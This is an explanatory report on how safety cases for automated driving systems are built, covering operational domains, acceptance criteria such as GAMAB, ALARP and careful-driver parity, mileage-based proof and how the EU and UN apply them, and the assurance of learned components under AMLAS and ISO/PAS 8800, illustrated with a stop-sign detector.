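# Safety cases for learned components in automated driving, and whether acceptance criteria carry over between programmes

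## What is a safety case for an automated vehicle?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Other industries wrote such arguments long before carmakers did, often only after a disaster. Developers of automated vehicles have since adopted the idea, and a UN regulation now requires such an argument for type approval (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*).

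The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so in a safety case the developer claims that the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is low enough to accept. A developer who has substantiated that claim for one city, one vehicle and one software release will want to reuse the work for the next. Some parts of the work carry over better than others.

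### Design domain and deployment domain

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is engaged. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to other traffic and choosing manoeuvres, but not picking the destination. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the term ADS applies from level 3 upwards. At level 3 a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over on request, at level 4 the system needs no such person within its limits, and a level 5 system would have no limits.

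Those limits make up the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, light, traffic and speeds for which engineers designed the ADS. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft of the standard that followed in 2023, sorts the conditions into scenery, environment and moving elements. Conditions can also depend on one another; in one example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h on a dry day but only 40 km/h in rain.

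An approval covers driving within an ODD, not driving in general, because nobody can list everything that happens on a public road. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary urban street, which has too many possible situations to specify exhaustively. Limiting the approval to an ODD reduces them to a set that engineers can analyse, though they will still miss some. The safety case gives no assurance that the automated function is safe outside the ODD. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), written by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA and its partners for Britain's Department for Transport, rejects "go-anywhere" approvals for the foreseeable future on the same grounds. Its example is a vehicle tested only in Greenwich and Coventry, which should not be approved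 for a route in Milton Keynes.

The ODD describes the conditions engineers designed the vehicle to handle. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions it will actually meet in a particular place and season. A TOD can contain conditions outside the ODD, and ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition covers everything in a TOD. The ADS therefore has to detect when it is leaving its ODD and fall back to a safe action, such as stopping. CCAM Taxonomy's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, makes the same distinction.

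When HORIBA MIRA consulted the field, a significant minority of respondents felt that an ODD was enough without a TOD, and some wanted to be able to approve a vehicle once and deploy it anywhere. HORIBA MIRA kept the TOD and asked that it specify the actual routes or areas, partly because hazards can be specific to a stretch of road.

Frequency is another reason to distinguish the TOD from the ODD. An ODD lists what may occur, but estimating risk requires a TOD that also records how often each thing occurs. Suppose two cities fit the same ODD of urban streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h, but the vehicle meets a pedestrian at a crossing every 200 metres in one and every 5 kilometres in the other. A system that mishandles the same small share of these encounters in both cities will fail 25 times as often per kilometre in the busier one.

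Engineers test an ADS in scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes with the actions and events that link them, such as a vehicle and a pedestrian both approaching a crossing without traffic lights. Scenarios of the same kind form a scenario family. These crossing encounters form one family, whatever the speeds and distances, and motorway cut-ins form another. A slice is a part of the ODD with particular attribute values, such as unlit roads in rain, for which engineers measure performance separately. A test drive that includes a crossing encounter on a wet night can count towards both the crossing family and the wet-night slice.

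### The parts of the argument

At the top of a safety case stands a very general claim. In the pattern that Hawkins and colleagues propose, the claim that the system is safe throughout its life splits into one about operation inside the defined context and one about what happens outside it. The inside branch then rests on the claim that the design deals adequately with every hazardous scenario the engineers have identified. Many levels further down come claims small enough to test. An invented one, that the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings in daylight, might look like this:

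- Claim: the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights in daylight.
  - Context: urban streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, dry or light rain.
  - Argument: yielding takes detection, prediction and braking, so show that each works.
    - Sub-claim: the ADS detects a pedestrian at the kerb while the vehicle can still stop.
      - Evidence: detection results on recordings of daytime crossings.
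      - Assumption: the people in the recordings resemble the people the vehicle will meet.
      - Defeater: daylight includes low sun shining into the cameras, and the recordings contain almost none.
    - Sub-claim: the ADS correctly predicts whether the pedestrian will step out.
      - Evidence: a comparison of its predictions with what pedestrians did next.
    - Sub-claim: when the ADS expects the pedestrian to cross, the vehicle stops short of the crossing.
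      - Evidence: braking trials on a test track and in simulation.

The argument is the step from the sub-claims to the claim. Here, it is that the vehicle yields if all three sub-claims hold. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case, which may be the argument itself. For example, someone might object that detecting a pedestrian at the kerb is no use when a parked van hides the pedestrian until the last second.

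*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out how to handle such doubts. Until someone has investigated the low-sun defeater, the sub-claim about detection and every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported, and the case is incomplete. The engineers then collect recordings with low sun. If detection remains reliable, they have refuted the defeater and can keep it on file for later assessors who have the same doubt. If detection gets worse, they have confirmed the defeater and must change the system or the case, perhaps by taking low sun out of the ODD, unless the flaw is insignificant and they accept it as a residual risk.

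This is meant to guard against confirmation bias, a real weakness of safety cases, since the people who write one usually want to conclude that the vehicle is safe. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which describes the approach at the robotaxi company Waymo, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the worry that only favourable information will be included. Loba and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, also warn that a team that gathers evidence before writing the argument tends to build the argument around whatever evidence it already has.

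Engineers usually draw the tree in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), claims are rectangles, argument steps (called strategies) are parallelograms, references to evidence are circles, and assumptions are ovals marked with an A. Drawing an argument lets a reader see where to object, but, as the club acknowledges, it does nothing to establish that the argument is true.

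Two of the notation's rules are important when a safety case moves. Context applies to everything beneath the claim it is attached to, so replacing "this city" with "that city" near the top means every claim below it needs review. The standard also warns against challenging valid evidence when the problem is how it is used. In the low-sun defeater, for example, the detection results are true but don't support a claim about all daylight. Likewise, results from one city remain true after a move to another, and the doubt is whether they support the new claim.

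A full case also needs reasons to trust each step in its argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk argument, which shows how the developer has reduced risk, from a confidence argument, which shows why anyone should believe the risk argument. In the crossing example, the confidence argument would cover, for example, who labelled the pedestrians in the recordings and how often the labels were wrong.

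### From criterion to test result

The example does not yet specify how often the vehicle may fail to yield, and "yields" cannot mean "yields every time". An acceptance criterion sets that limit. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as Favarò and colleagues quote it, treats it as the criterion that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. For the crossing, the criterion might be that the vehicle fails to yield no more often than a careful human driver, though whether that is the right comparison is disputed.

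A threshold is the number that makes the criterion testable in a given setting. If observers at one city's crossings find that careful drivers fail to yield in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the threshold there is a failure probability of p = 0.0001 per encounter. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) notes that current approaches rely heavily on databases of fatal crashes or on studies of everyday driving. Numbers from these sources depend on how people drive and how records are kept in the place where the data were collected.

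A validation target is the test result that counts as showing that the vehicle meets the criterion, often a quantity of driving in hours or miles. If the vehicle's true failure probability were exactly p, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)^n. Asking for that chance to be no more than 5 per cent gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p,

which for p = 0.0001 comes to about 30,000 failure-free encounters. In the city with an encounter every 200 metres the test vehicles would need some 6,000 kilometres to collect them, and in the city with one every 5 kilometres, 150,000.

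The calculation holds only if the encounters are independent, the software does not change during the test, and the mix of people, lighting and crossings matches the TOD. A vehicle that misses the target is not necessarily unsafe. After 10,000 clean encounters it may well be better than a careful driver, but nobody has shown that yet.

### What a developer might carry over

A programme is one development and deployment effort, defined by its vehicle, software, use and area of operation. Changing any of these makes it a different programme, at least for the safety case. In 2023, for example, Waymo used the same ADS to carry passengers and move goods, but the approach that Favarò and colleagues describe covers only the passenger service without a human driver. They note that this choice affects which validation targets are appropriate. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving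 systems* (2024) ties a safety case to a given feature, such as a highway pilot or automated valet parking, in a given environment.

When a developer says that an acceptance criterion "transfers" to a new programme, they may mean the principle, the threshold or the evidence. Moving the crossing case to a second city shows the difference between them.

The principle that an automated vehicle should be no worse than a careful human driver is the easiest to carry over between programmes, because it contains no number specific to one place. It still does not carry over automatically. The functional safety standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", and another society might require a stricter principle.

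Developers have to measure the threshold again for the second city. If careful drivers there fail to yield only once in 20,000 encounters, the same principle halves the threshold and doubles the validation target to about 60,000 encounters. HORIBA MIRA advises against any universal number for acceptable risk and wants developers to argue what risk is acceptable for each system and each deployment.

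The 30,000 clean encounters recorded as evidence in the first city would be half of what the second requires, and they count in full only if the two cities' crossings, pedestrians and light are similar enough. HORIBA MIRA would let a developer with a good record in similar places do less testing on the new route, but not skip it. If the developer releases new software in the original city, the principle and the threshold still apply, but the evidence is in question because it describes how the old release behaved.

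Learned components, the parts of an ADS whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, make all of this harder. A reviewer can check a hand-written braking rule line by line against its specification, but no one can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so a learned detector has no complete specification to be checked against. ISO also describes systems that behave hazardously although free of faults, for example because they fail to perceive their surroundings correctly, and singles out machine learning as a case where this matters. Loba and colleagues explain that, for automated vehicles in general, gaps in knowledge leave the requirements incomplete, which in turn leaves the testing incomplete. The safety case then depends heavily on data. HORIBA MIRA asks for audits of both training and test data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance,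 but a good score on well-chosen data does not show that a component will perform as well in other conditions. A detector trained on summer streets may miss people under umbrellas in a wetter city, even though its code has not changed.

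## How safe does the vehicle have to be, and who says so?

An automated vehicle has to be free of unreasonable risk, but that phrase doesn't specify how many crashes are too many. Under ISO 26262, the answer depends on society's moral concepts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles, is more specific. It defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations" within the ODD. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion and has to justify it. By granting approval, the authority accepts the residual risk for the vehicle's entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety afterwards.

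Manual driving is only one possible benchmark. Engineers have several principles for deciding how much risk to accept, some borrowed from the railways and other older industries, and these can lead to different numerical limits for the same vehicle.

### Five principles

Each year, the taxis in an invented city drive 50 million hours and are involved in crashes that kill ten people. The death rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one death every 5 million hours. A company wants to replace these taxis with automated ones.

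Under GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "at least as good overall"), a new system must be at least as safe as the comparable system it replaces. The ceiling for the new taxis is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The rule works well when a railway replaces one signalling system with another. But no earlier technical system does what a driverless taxi does, so the developer has to compare it with human drivers, their vehicles and the roads they use. The developer must also decide which drivers to use for the comparison, since the city's private cars may have a different death rate from its taxis. Because the rule applies to overall safety, a better record in daylight can offset a worse one at night.

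Positive risk balance is a closely related criterion. A 2020 ISO technical report on automated driving explains it as the expectation that automated vehicles will crash less, on average, than human drivers. For the city, any rate below 2 × 10⁻⁷ would satisfy it, however small the improvement. The criterion also does not specify what to count in the balance. If the new taxis attract passengers who used to take the train, more people could die in total even though each taxi hour is safer than before.

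Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the risk to each individual. The railway standard EN 50126 takes the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, and allows a new technical system to add no more than a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵, because people are exposed to many such systems at once. To convert this to an hourly limit, the developer has to assume how many hours a year each person is exposed. The limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for a passenger who rides 100 hours a year, and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for one who rides 500. It does not depend on how dangerous the old taxis were, so a fleet that halved the city's deaths could still exceed it.

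ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the developer to keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. If another sensor would prevent one death a year in the city, the developer should probably fit it for 2 million euros but probably not for 2 billion. ALARP doesn't specify where between those sums the duty ends, so somebody has to decide, and the answer changes as sensors get cheaper. ALARP also needs an upper limit, above which the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as that limit for members of the public. Without a limit, a developer could justify deploying a sign detector that misreads one stop sign in 200 merely because nobody can build a better one.

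The fifth principle is parity with a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than parity with the average driver, because the city's ten deaths include some caused by drunk, exhausted or speeding drivers. Suppose such drivers account for four of the deaths and a tenth of the hours. The remaining drivers then account for six deaths in 45 million hours, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The figure depends on who counts as careful. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the European Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) warn that aggregate crash data do not separate careful drivers from the rest, and that the people involved in fatal crashes are not typical of careful drivers. They suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by setting a stricter threshold.

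### The careful driver in UN rules

The draft UN regulation on automated driving also uses the careful driver as its standard. It requires an ADS in mixed traffic to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in The Yomiuri Shimbun's *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026), but sets no strict numerical goals. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the companion global technical regulation, also in draft at the time, required both this and freedom from unreasonable risk. A vehicle that generally drives as well as a careful person but has a known fault that its maker could cheaply repair would arguably meet the first requirement but fail the second.

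The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026, with support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States (UN News, 2026). The type-approval regulation, No. 185, still has to pass a six-month waiting period. The United Nations notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object in that time (United Nations, 2026).

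Manufacturers can largely choose how to show parity with a careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a passage proposed for the official guidance. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver concept and how they account for national differences. They may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination of approaches, and none is preferred by default. Manufacturers that use data on a population of drivers must select, process and interpret the data appropriately. In a behaviour-based approach, a manufacturer might list what careful drivers do, such as slowing beside parked cars that could hide a child, and check that the ADS does the same.

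The guidance is not final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a draft of 13 November 2026 and possible adoption by the UN forum in March 2027.

This freedom creates a problem for mutual recognition, the UN arrangement that lets manufacturers export an approved car among about 60 participating countries without further tests. Two manufacturers could derive different thresholds from the same principle, and both approvals would be valid abroad. The proposed passage on national differences addresses part of the problem, since a manufacturer would have to explain why, for example, a comparison with German drivers is good enough for Japan.

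### A ceiling and a reference driver

ISO 34502, a standard on scenario-based testing of an ADS, allows two kinds of criterion. The first is a ceiling on the rate of harmful events, such as the 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour in the invented city. The second requires the ADS to match the performance of a reference driver in given scenarios. The reference driver is usually a mathematical model of how a careful person reacts. When another car cuts in, the ADS must avoid a collision if the modelled driver would have braked in time. A crash is not a failure if the modelled driver would also have crashed, though engineers still want the impact to be as gentle as possible.

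The EU regulation contains scenario tests of a similar kind, but for cut-ins the yardstick is the braking of an automated vehicle and not of a human driver. The ADS must avoid the collision if the time to collision when the other vehicle enters the lane is at least

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the closing speed, β the maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. With the regulation's values for an ordinary car (6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s) and a closing speed of 60 km/h, this comes to 1.64 seconds. A delay of 0.1 seconds is far shorter than any human driver could manage. For a vehicle with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked hard, the assumed deceleration is only 2.4 m/s² and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. The threshold for a single scenario family thus more than doubles with a change of vehicle. The requirement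 applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

Most developers use both forms, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A ceiling covers everything that happens on the road, including situations nobody thought of, but it takes an enormous amount of driving to test and gives engineers little idea of what to fix. Scenario tests have clear results, and engineers can run them in simulation before the vehicle carries passengers. But they cover only the scenarios somebody wrote down, and a vehicle could pass them all while the number of people it will kill per million hours remains unknown. Waymo, for example, judges its releases against twelve criteria that include both forms. EU approval requires both the scenario tests and an acceptance criterion for the residual risk.

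Developers can also connect the two. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a method in which engineers simulate many variations of each scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs in the ODD. This gives an estimated rate of harm to compare with the ceiling. They caution that adding up the residual risks can mislead, because most of what remains lies in rare and unusual conditions. The weights also depend on location. If drivers in a second city cut in twice as often, the estimated rate won't carry over, even if the simulation result for cut-ins does.

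### The EU's indicative rate

The EU regulation gives one figure for the ceiling, in a footnote. Using EU crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, the Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death in 10 million hours) as a possible criterion for bringing an ADS to market in "comparable transport services and situations". The Commission describes the figure as indicative and aggregated, and a manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with such services.

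The criterion depends on which services count as "comparable". Ciuffo and colleagues pair an automated shuttle with buses, a robotaxi with taxis, a hub-to-hub vehicle with trucks and automated valet parking with ordinary parking. The same vehicle would therefore have one comparator as a taxi and another as a shuttle. The indicative rate, which they describe as only an example, fits neither use exactly because it averages over the whole transport system. They recommend deriving a more suitable threshold for each use and ODD, and where relevant for each country. If nobody has data on a comparable service, the manufacturer need not use non-comparable data and can propose expert judgement or another approach to the authority. They also suggest tightening the criterion over time.

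The unit also matters. In 10 million hours, a shuttle averaging 20 km/h covers 200 million kilometres, while a motorway truck averaging 80 km/h covers 800 million. A single ceiling on deaths per hour therefore permits the shuttle four times as many deaths per kilometre. Whether that is fair depends on whether the shuttle's passengers would otherwise have spent the same time or travelled the same distance by bus, and in practice they would probably have done roughly both. A slow automated shuttle can be safer than a faster bus per hour but more dangerous per kilometre.

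The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March, amends the regulation but leaves the definition of unreasonable risk, the duty to set an acceptance criterion and the footnote unchanged. It revises several other definitions and adds requirements for automated valet parking, in preparation for approving such systems in unlimited numbers. For valet parking, it also replaces some of the scenario tests with a stricter rule. At no more than 30 km/h, the vehicle must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path.

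### Proof by mileage

One way to show that a vehicle stays under a fatality ceiling is to drive it and count the deaths. The arithmetic is the same as for the pedestrian crossings. If fatal crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, it takes about 3 / λ kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ per kilometre. Measured in hours, the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. Outside valet parking, the EU still limits a fully automated vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to drive 30 million hours.

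A vehicle twice as safe as the ceiling requires would still cause 1.5 deaths on average in 30 million hours, so it would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by causing none. A vehicle ten times as safe as required would pass about three times in four. If one death occurs, the factor of 3 becomes 4.7, and the developer needs about 47 million hours in total.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 per cent means a vehicle worse than the ceiling would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The figure is easily misread as the probability that the vehicle is safe. To state that probability, an assessor also has to say what it was before the test, based for example on the vehicle's design and earlier verification.

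Zhao and colleagues point out that the rate also changes in practice, because companies update their software and move into new areas while they accumulate mileage. Zhao and colleagues think a fatality rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per mile is a likely eventual target for automated vehicles. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles by the same arithmetic, and hardly any software release will stay in use that long. They propose using prior knowledge to reduce the driving needed, but accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

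Developers can also count events that are more frequent than deaths. Ciuffo and colleagues list injuries, collisions and the energy of impact as possible metrics. If injury crashes are 100 times as common as fatal ones, a developer can test a limit on their rate with a hundredth of the driving. But a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if the ratio between the two is known, and a ratio taken from human crashes may not hold for an ADS. For example, an ADS might avoid most low-speed collisions but still fail to detect a pedestrian on a fast, dark road.

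### What an average can hide

The safety engineer Philip Koopman and others object that a good average can hide a shift of risk from some road users to others. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and automated vehicles would kill 30 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a quarter, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half, and many of the people facing more danger would never ride in one of these vehicles. The new fleet would still satisfy GAMAB and positive risk balance, and it would reduce overall risk as the EU defines it.

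The objection also concerns negligent driving in single events. When a human driver runs a red light and kills someone, thirty previous years of safe driving do not excuse it in court. An automated vehicle that does the same has driven negligently by any ordinary standard, and on this view the fleet's low crash rate does not excuse it either.

Those who rely on averages can answer that refusing the fleet in the example would result in 25 more deaths a year. This is a serious argument, and it would be decisive if the only choice were between this fleet and none. Usually, though, the authority can also ask the developer to improve pedestrian detection first, or to keep the vehicles off the streets where most pedestrians are.

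A developer could also set a separate ceiling for each group. The regulation allows this, since manufacturers can choose their metrics, but lower ceilings take more driving to demonstrate. If pedestrian deaths may make up 30 per cent of the EU's indicative rate, their ceiling is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and demonstrating it takes 100 million hours without a pedestrian death, compared with 30 million hours without any death for the overall rate. For smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, driving enough hours is not feasible, so the developer has to rely on scenario tests.

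In the EU, approval never rests on average risk alone. In town and on rural roads, the ADS must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h while the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h. It must obey the country's traffic rules, and it may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. A manufacturer can't make up for breaking these rules with a low death rate elsewhere. The rules do leave gaps. For instance, when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the ADS only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Ciuffo and colleagues add that a scenario-based estimate of residual risk shows the authority where the risk is highest, so that it can check that the manufacturer has taken extra measures there.

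Any large fleet will sooner or later do something that would count as negligent in a human, so defenders of averages can argue that forbidding every such event demands zero risk, which no human driver meets either. This is fair for a single event but much weaker when a mistake can recur. A fleet shares its software, so the fault that made one vehicle run a red light may be present in all of them. EU in-service reporting reflects this by requiring a manufacturer to tell the authorities about a safety problem it needs to remedy within one month of learning of it, however good the fleet's average is.

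## How does a safety case argue for a part that was learned from data?

A safety case for a learned component has to show that the component is safe enough even though nobody could specify its behaviour in full. ISO 26262, the established standard for vehicle electronics and software, is of limited help because it deals with malfunctions. Under the standard, engineers specify what a part should do, then guard against systematic faults, such as a bug in the code, and random hardware failures, such as a corrupted memory cell. A pedestrian detector can miss a child in a dark coat even when it has no such fault or failure.

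ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) explains that the weakness may lie in the specification, for example if nobody considered people lying in the road, or in performance, if the detector misses people it was meant to recognise. A triggering condition, such as low sun, then turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. Engineers look for as many triggering conditions as they can, make the vehicle safe in the known ones, and estimate how likely it is to meet unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and start again.

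ISO 21448 leaves each company to decide what evidence to collect and why it is sufficient, as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) note in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Those decisions are most of the work in making a safety case for a model trained on data.

### The six stages of AMLAS

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for arguing that a learned component is safe, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run alongside development. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template for part of the safety case, with blanks for the component, requirements and test results. Patterns save effort, but the York team warns that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

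The first step is to set the scope of the safety claim, which is that the component meets its assigned safety requirements within a described vehicle and environment. The evidence consists of those descriptions and the vehicle's hazard analysis. AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis is right, so the argument fails if the analysis missed a hazard. This happened with an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Deployment revealed an unlisted hazard, which was that the tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

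In the requirements stage, developers translate a requirement such as "detect stop signs in time" into numbers for training and testing. They claim that the translation preserves the original meaning, and support this with expert review or simulations of a component that meets the new requirements. The usual weakness is a metric that does not match the danger. In Borg and colleagues' tests, for example, a pedestrian counted as a false detection if the detector drew an inaccurate box around them, even though braking would have been correct.

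At the data stage, developers claim that the data are sufficient to develop and test the model. They check the data for relevance to the vehicle and its environment, completeness across conditions, accuracy of labels and balance between classes. The evidence consists of data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and the check results. Developers often reuse data from another setting, and the argument fails if nobody examines how the settings differ.

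For the learning stage, the developers claim that they chose a suitable model and training process, and that the model meets its requirements on internal test data. They support these claims with a development log and the test results. But if they train a hundred candidate models and keep the one with the best score on this data, that score is partly due to luck.

Verification therefore uses data that had no influence on development. An independent team collects the data and includes more difficult but realistic cases than the vehicle would normally meet. The claim is that the model meets its requirements on these data too, and the evidence is the test results, sometimes supported by mathematical proof. For some networks, engineers can prove that small changes to an image never change the output. These methods don't yet scale to many networks used in industry, and a small change in pixel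 values may not correspond to anything that happens on a road. The tests lose their value if data leak between the development and verification sets, for example if neighbouring frames from one video end up in both.

At deployment, the claim is that the component still meets its requirements inside the vehicle. The evidence comes from tests on the actual hardware, integration tests and a plan for monitoring the component in use. A car's computer may store the model's weights at lower precision than the development computer, which can reduce performance. Traffic may also change after the tests. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development. Paterson and colleagues do include monitoring, but list its design as an open question.

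### How ISO/PAS 8800 organises the work

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the same subject for road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is an ISO document that can precede a full standard. According to an August 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the specification adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. It applies to any AI method in a safety-related vehicle function, whereas AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

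The main product of AMLAS is the argument, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes a whole life cycle in which the argument is one of many products. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must also analyse the causes of the model's errors, manage data sets over time, justify their confidence in software tools, and plan for retraining and renewed approval. If the AI system misses a requirement, or meets it only in some conditions, they must tell the engineers responsible for the surrounding system, who can then compensate, for instance by lowering the vehicle's speed in fog.

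ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how safe the result has to be. ISO explains in the draft that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk. ISO instead asks for an argument specific to each project, and leaves hazard analysis to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates for the component, and that no one has done this for level 3 systems.

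How well the specification fits depends on the component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. That system has no complex sensors, so the specification needs only ISO 26262 alongside it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment (getting a model to act on the values its designers intended).

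### A stop-sign detector, step by step

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example by one of the developers of AMLAS, published by BSI, Britain's national standards body. It follows a traffic-sign detector through one pass of the life cycle, with stop signs as the main case. The detector draws a box around each sign in the camera images and labels it. Other software tracks the signs and decides when to brake.

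The work begins with the vehicle. A safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins does not give the number. The camera photographs each sign many times as the vehicle approaches, so the engineers convert the limit into requirements for single frames:

- The detector finds a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
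- The probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists is below 1 per cent per frame.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

For training and testing, Hawkins combines all three into one metric, mean average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose the minimum score for keeping a box. If they lower it, the detector finds more of the signs (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of its boxes is correct (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and "mean" refers to averaging over object classes or over stricter and looser definitions of a correct box. A box is correct if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew, as measured by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The requirement is a mean average precision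 of at least 0.90.

A detector can score 0.90 and still fail the original requirement. One that always found 90 per cent of the signs and never found the rest, with no false alarms, would score 0.90 but miss signs in 10 per cent of frames, twice what the requirement allows. Hawkins recognises that developers have to justify the 0.90 against all three requirements, but the example does not include the calculation.

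The score also has to hold across a range of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data should represent every one that can occur. The full data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class, so real images alone could not cover every combination for stop signs, even before a fifth are set aside for internal testing. Hawkins finds too few samples with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

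The images come from Germany, although the vehicle will drive in Britain. Hawkins accepts them because the German camera has the same resolution as the vehicle's own and performs comparably, and because the developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain. But the images still lack the British signs that Germany does not have, and another requirement is that the data contain equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. Signs also stand mostly on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain. The reuse is easier to defend for stop signs, which look nearly the same in both countries.

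The developers also carry over part of the model. They start from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles meet similar scenes. If that assumption is wrong, it does less harm, because they retrain the network and test the result. They then train many candidates, discard those that fail the requirements, and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms.

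An independent team verifies the chosen model on difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Fog matters most for this vehicle's sensors, and the aim is to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team adds artificial haze to the images, and the model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example, describe such a plot of score against haze as illustrative. To complete the argument, someone would have to show how far a person can see at that level, whether real fog on the route gets thicker than that, and how well drivers spot stop signs in it. If the model falls short, Hawkins suggests adding a requirement that the vehicle not drive in fog above a certain level.

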